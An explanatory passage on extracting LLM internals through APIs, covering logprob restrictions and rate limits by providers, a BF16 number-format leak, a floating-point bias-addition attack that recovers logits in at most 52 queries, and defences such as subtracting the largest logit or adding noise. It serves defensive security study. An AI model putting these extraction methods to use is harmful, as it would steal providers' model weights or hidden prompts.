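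Google also changed its API after the disclosure, though Carlini and colleagues don't describe how. The request format in Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* now has no field for logit bias, which rules out the attacks in the table. It allows between 1 and 20 logprobs but doesn't list the models that return them. J_Kvt found that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reply on Google's forum said they were intentionally left out of the Gemini 3 series. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that they had worked on two earlier Gemini 3 previews until Google's service began refusing the requests. The forum reply covers only the 3 series, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs.

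Google has used rate limits too. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reported that after three calls, the API returned an error for reaching the daily maximum of requests with logprobs. At three requests a day each, even the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported would take 58 days to send the 4.2 million queries in the first row of the attack table. But the developer called the feature unusable, and most honest customers would probably agree.

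None of these announcements mentions extraction as the reason for withdrawing logprobs. OpenAI's restriction depends on the reasoning setting, so it may have more to do with how reasoning models work than with security. Neither company's description of its logprob settings mentions deliberate noise, though a provider could add it without saying so.

### Leaks from number formats

Even an API with sensible limits can reveal information through the way its computers store numbers. Zhang and colleagues used the number-format attack described earlier on both GPT-4o, where they found a 16-bit format called BF16, and Gemini 2.0, which uses 32-bit logits.

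In BF16, every number between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 0.125. If all the logits lie in that range, the differences between logprobs are also multiples of 0.125, a pattern that 20 unrelated numbers would almost never produce. Rounding the reported logprobs to two decimals would leave the pattern visible, but rounding to one would hide it. Revealing that the model uses BF16 matters little, though, and the format's rounding errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.036 in this range, are too small to protect the output layer.

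Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a leak that doesn't require logprobs. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875, so customers couldn't distinguish the two pairs if arithmetic were exact. But computers round numbers, and the gap between neighbouring numbers they can store doubles at every power of two. If a customer's biases push the logits past 32, the two pairs can round differently, which may change which token has the highest logit.

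A customer can recover the original logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries by comparing the tokens chosen near such a boundary. This requires 32-bit arithmetic, a temperature of 0, logits that don't vary between repeated queries, and a rough idea of their range. Chen and Gong succeeded on all 128 test inputs to the open model Qwen3-0.6B in each of three widely used serving programs. They also recovered the whole output layer of a very small model, up to a change of basis, from its chosen tokens alone.

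An extractor gains little in practice from the new attack, because earlier attacks already recover the differences between the rows of W and the new one adds only the part that all rows share. A simple fix is for the service to subtract the largest logit from every logit before it adds the bias, which makes both pairs in the example 0 and −2. In controlled tests, this removed every difference that Chen and Gong had observed and left the model's choice of tokens unchanged.

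### Where randomness still adds something

Separating logit bias from the reported logprobs is a better first step than noise for protecting the output layer. It doesn't affect most customers, whereas decoding noise strong enough to hide Mistral-7B's width lowered the model's exam scores. Noise becomes useful if customers need biases that change the reported logprobs, or if the provider also wants to hinder the text-only attack. Hindering that attack with noise requires decoding noise, and restricting logit bias or low temperatures may still do less harm.

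Simple limits on logit bias do much less against the other two kinds of extraction. Someone training a copy can learn from ordinary top-20 lists, and someone looking for a hidden prompt can combine such lists over many steps. To defend against either, the provider has to withhold scores or blur them. Blurred scores remain useful to customers who average over long texts, but customers who need a single accurate score may prefer a clear refusal. When a secret leaks through the generated text, as the PIN did, withholding scores doesn't help, and the provider has to change the text or keep the secret out of the prompt.

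Noise also has an advantage against suspected copiers. If a provider cuts off an account's logprobs, the owner sees an error at once and can switch to another account. Slightly altered scores may go unnoticed for longer, so an attacker who doesn't compare accounts may spend money collecting bad data.
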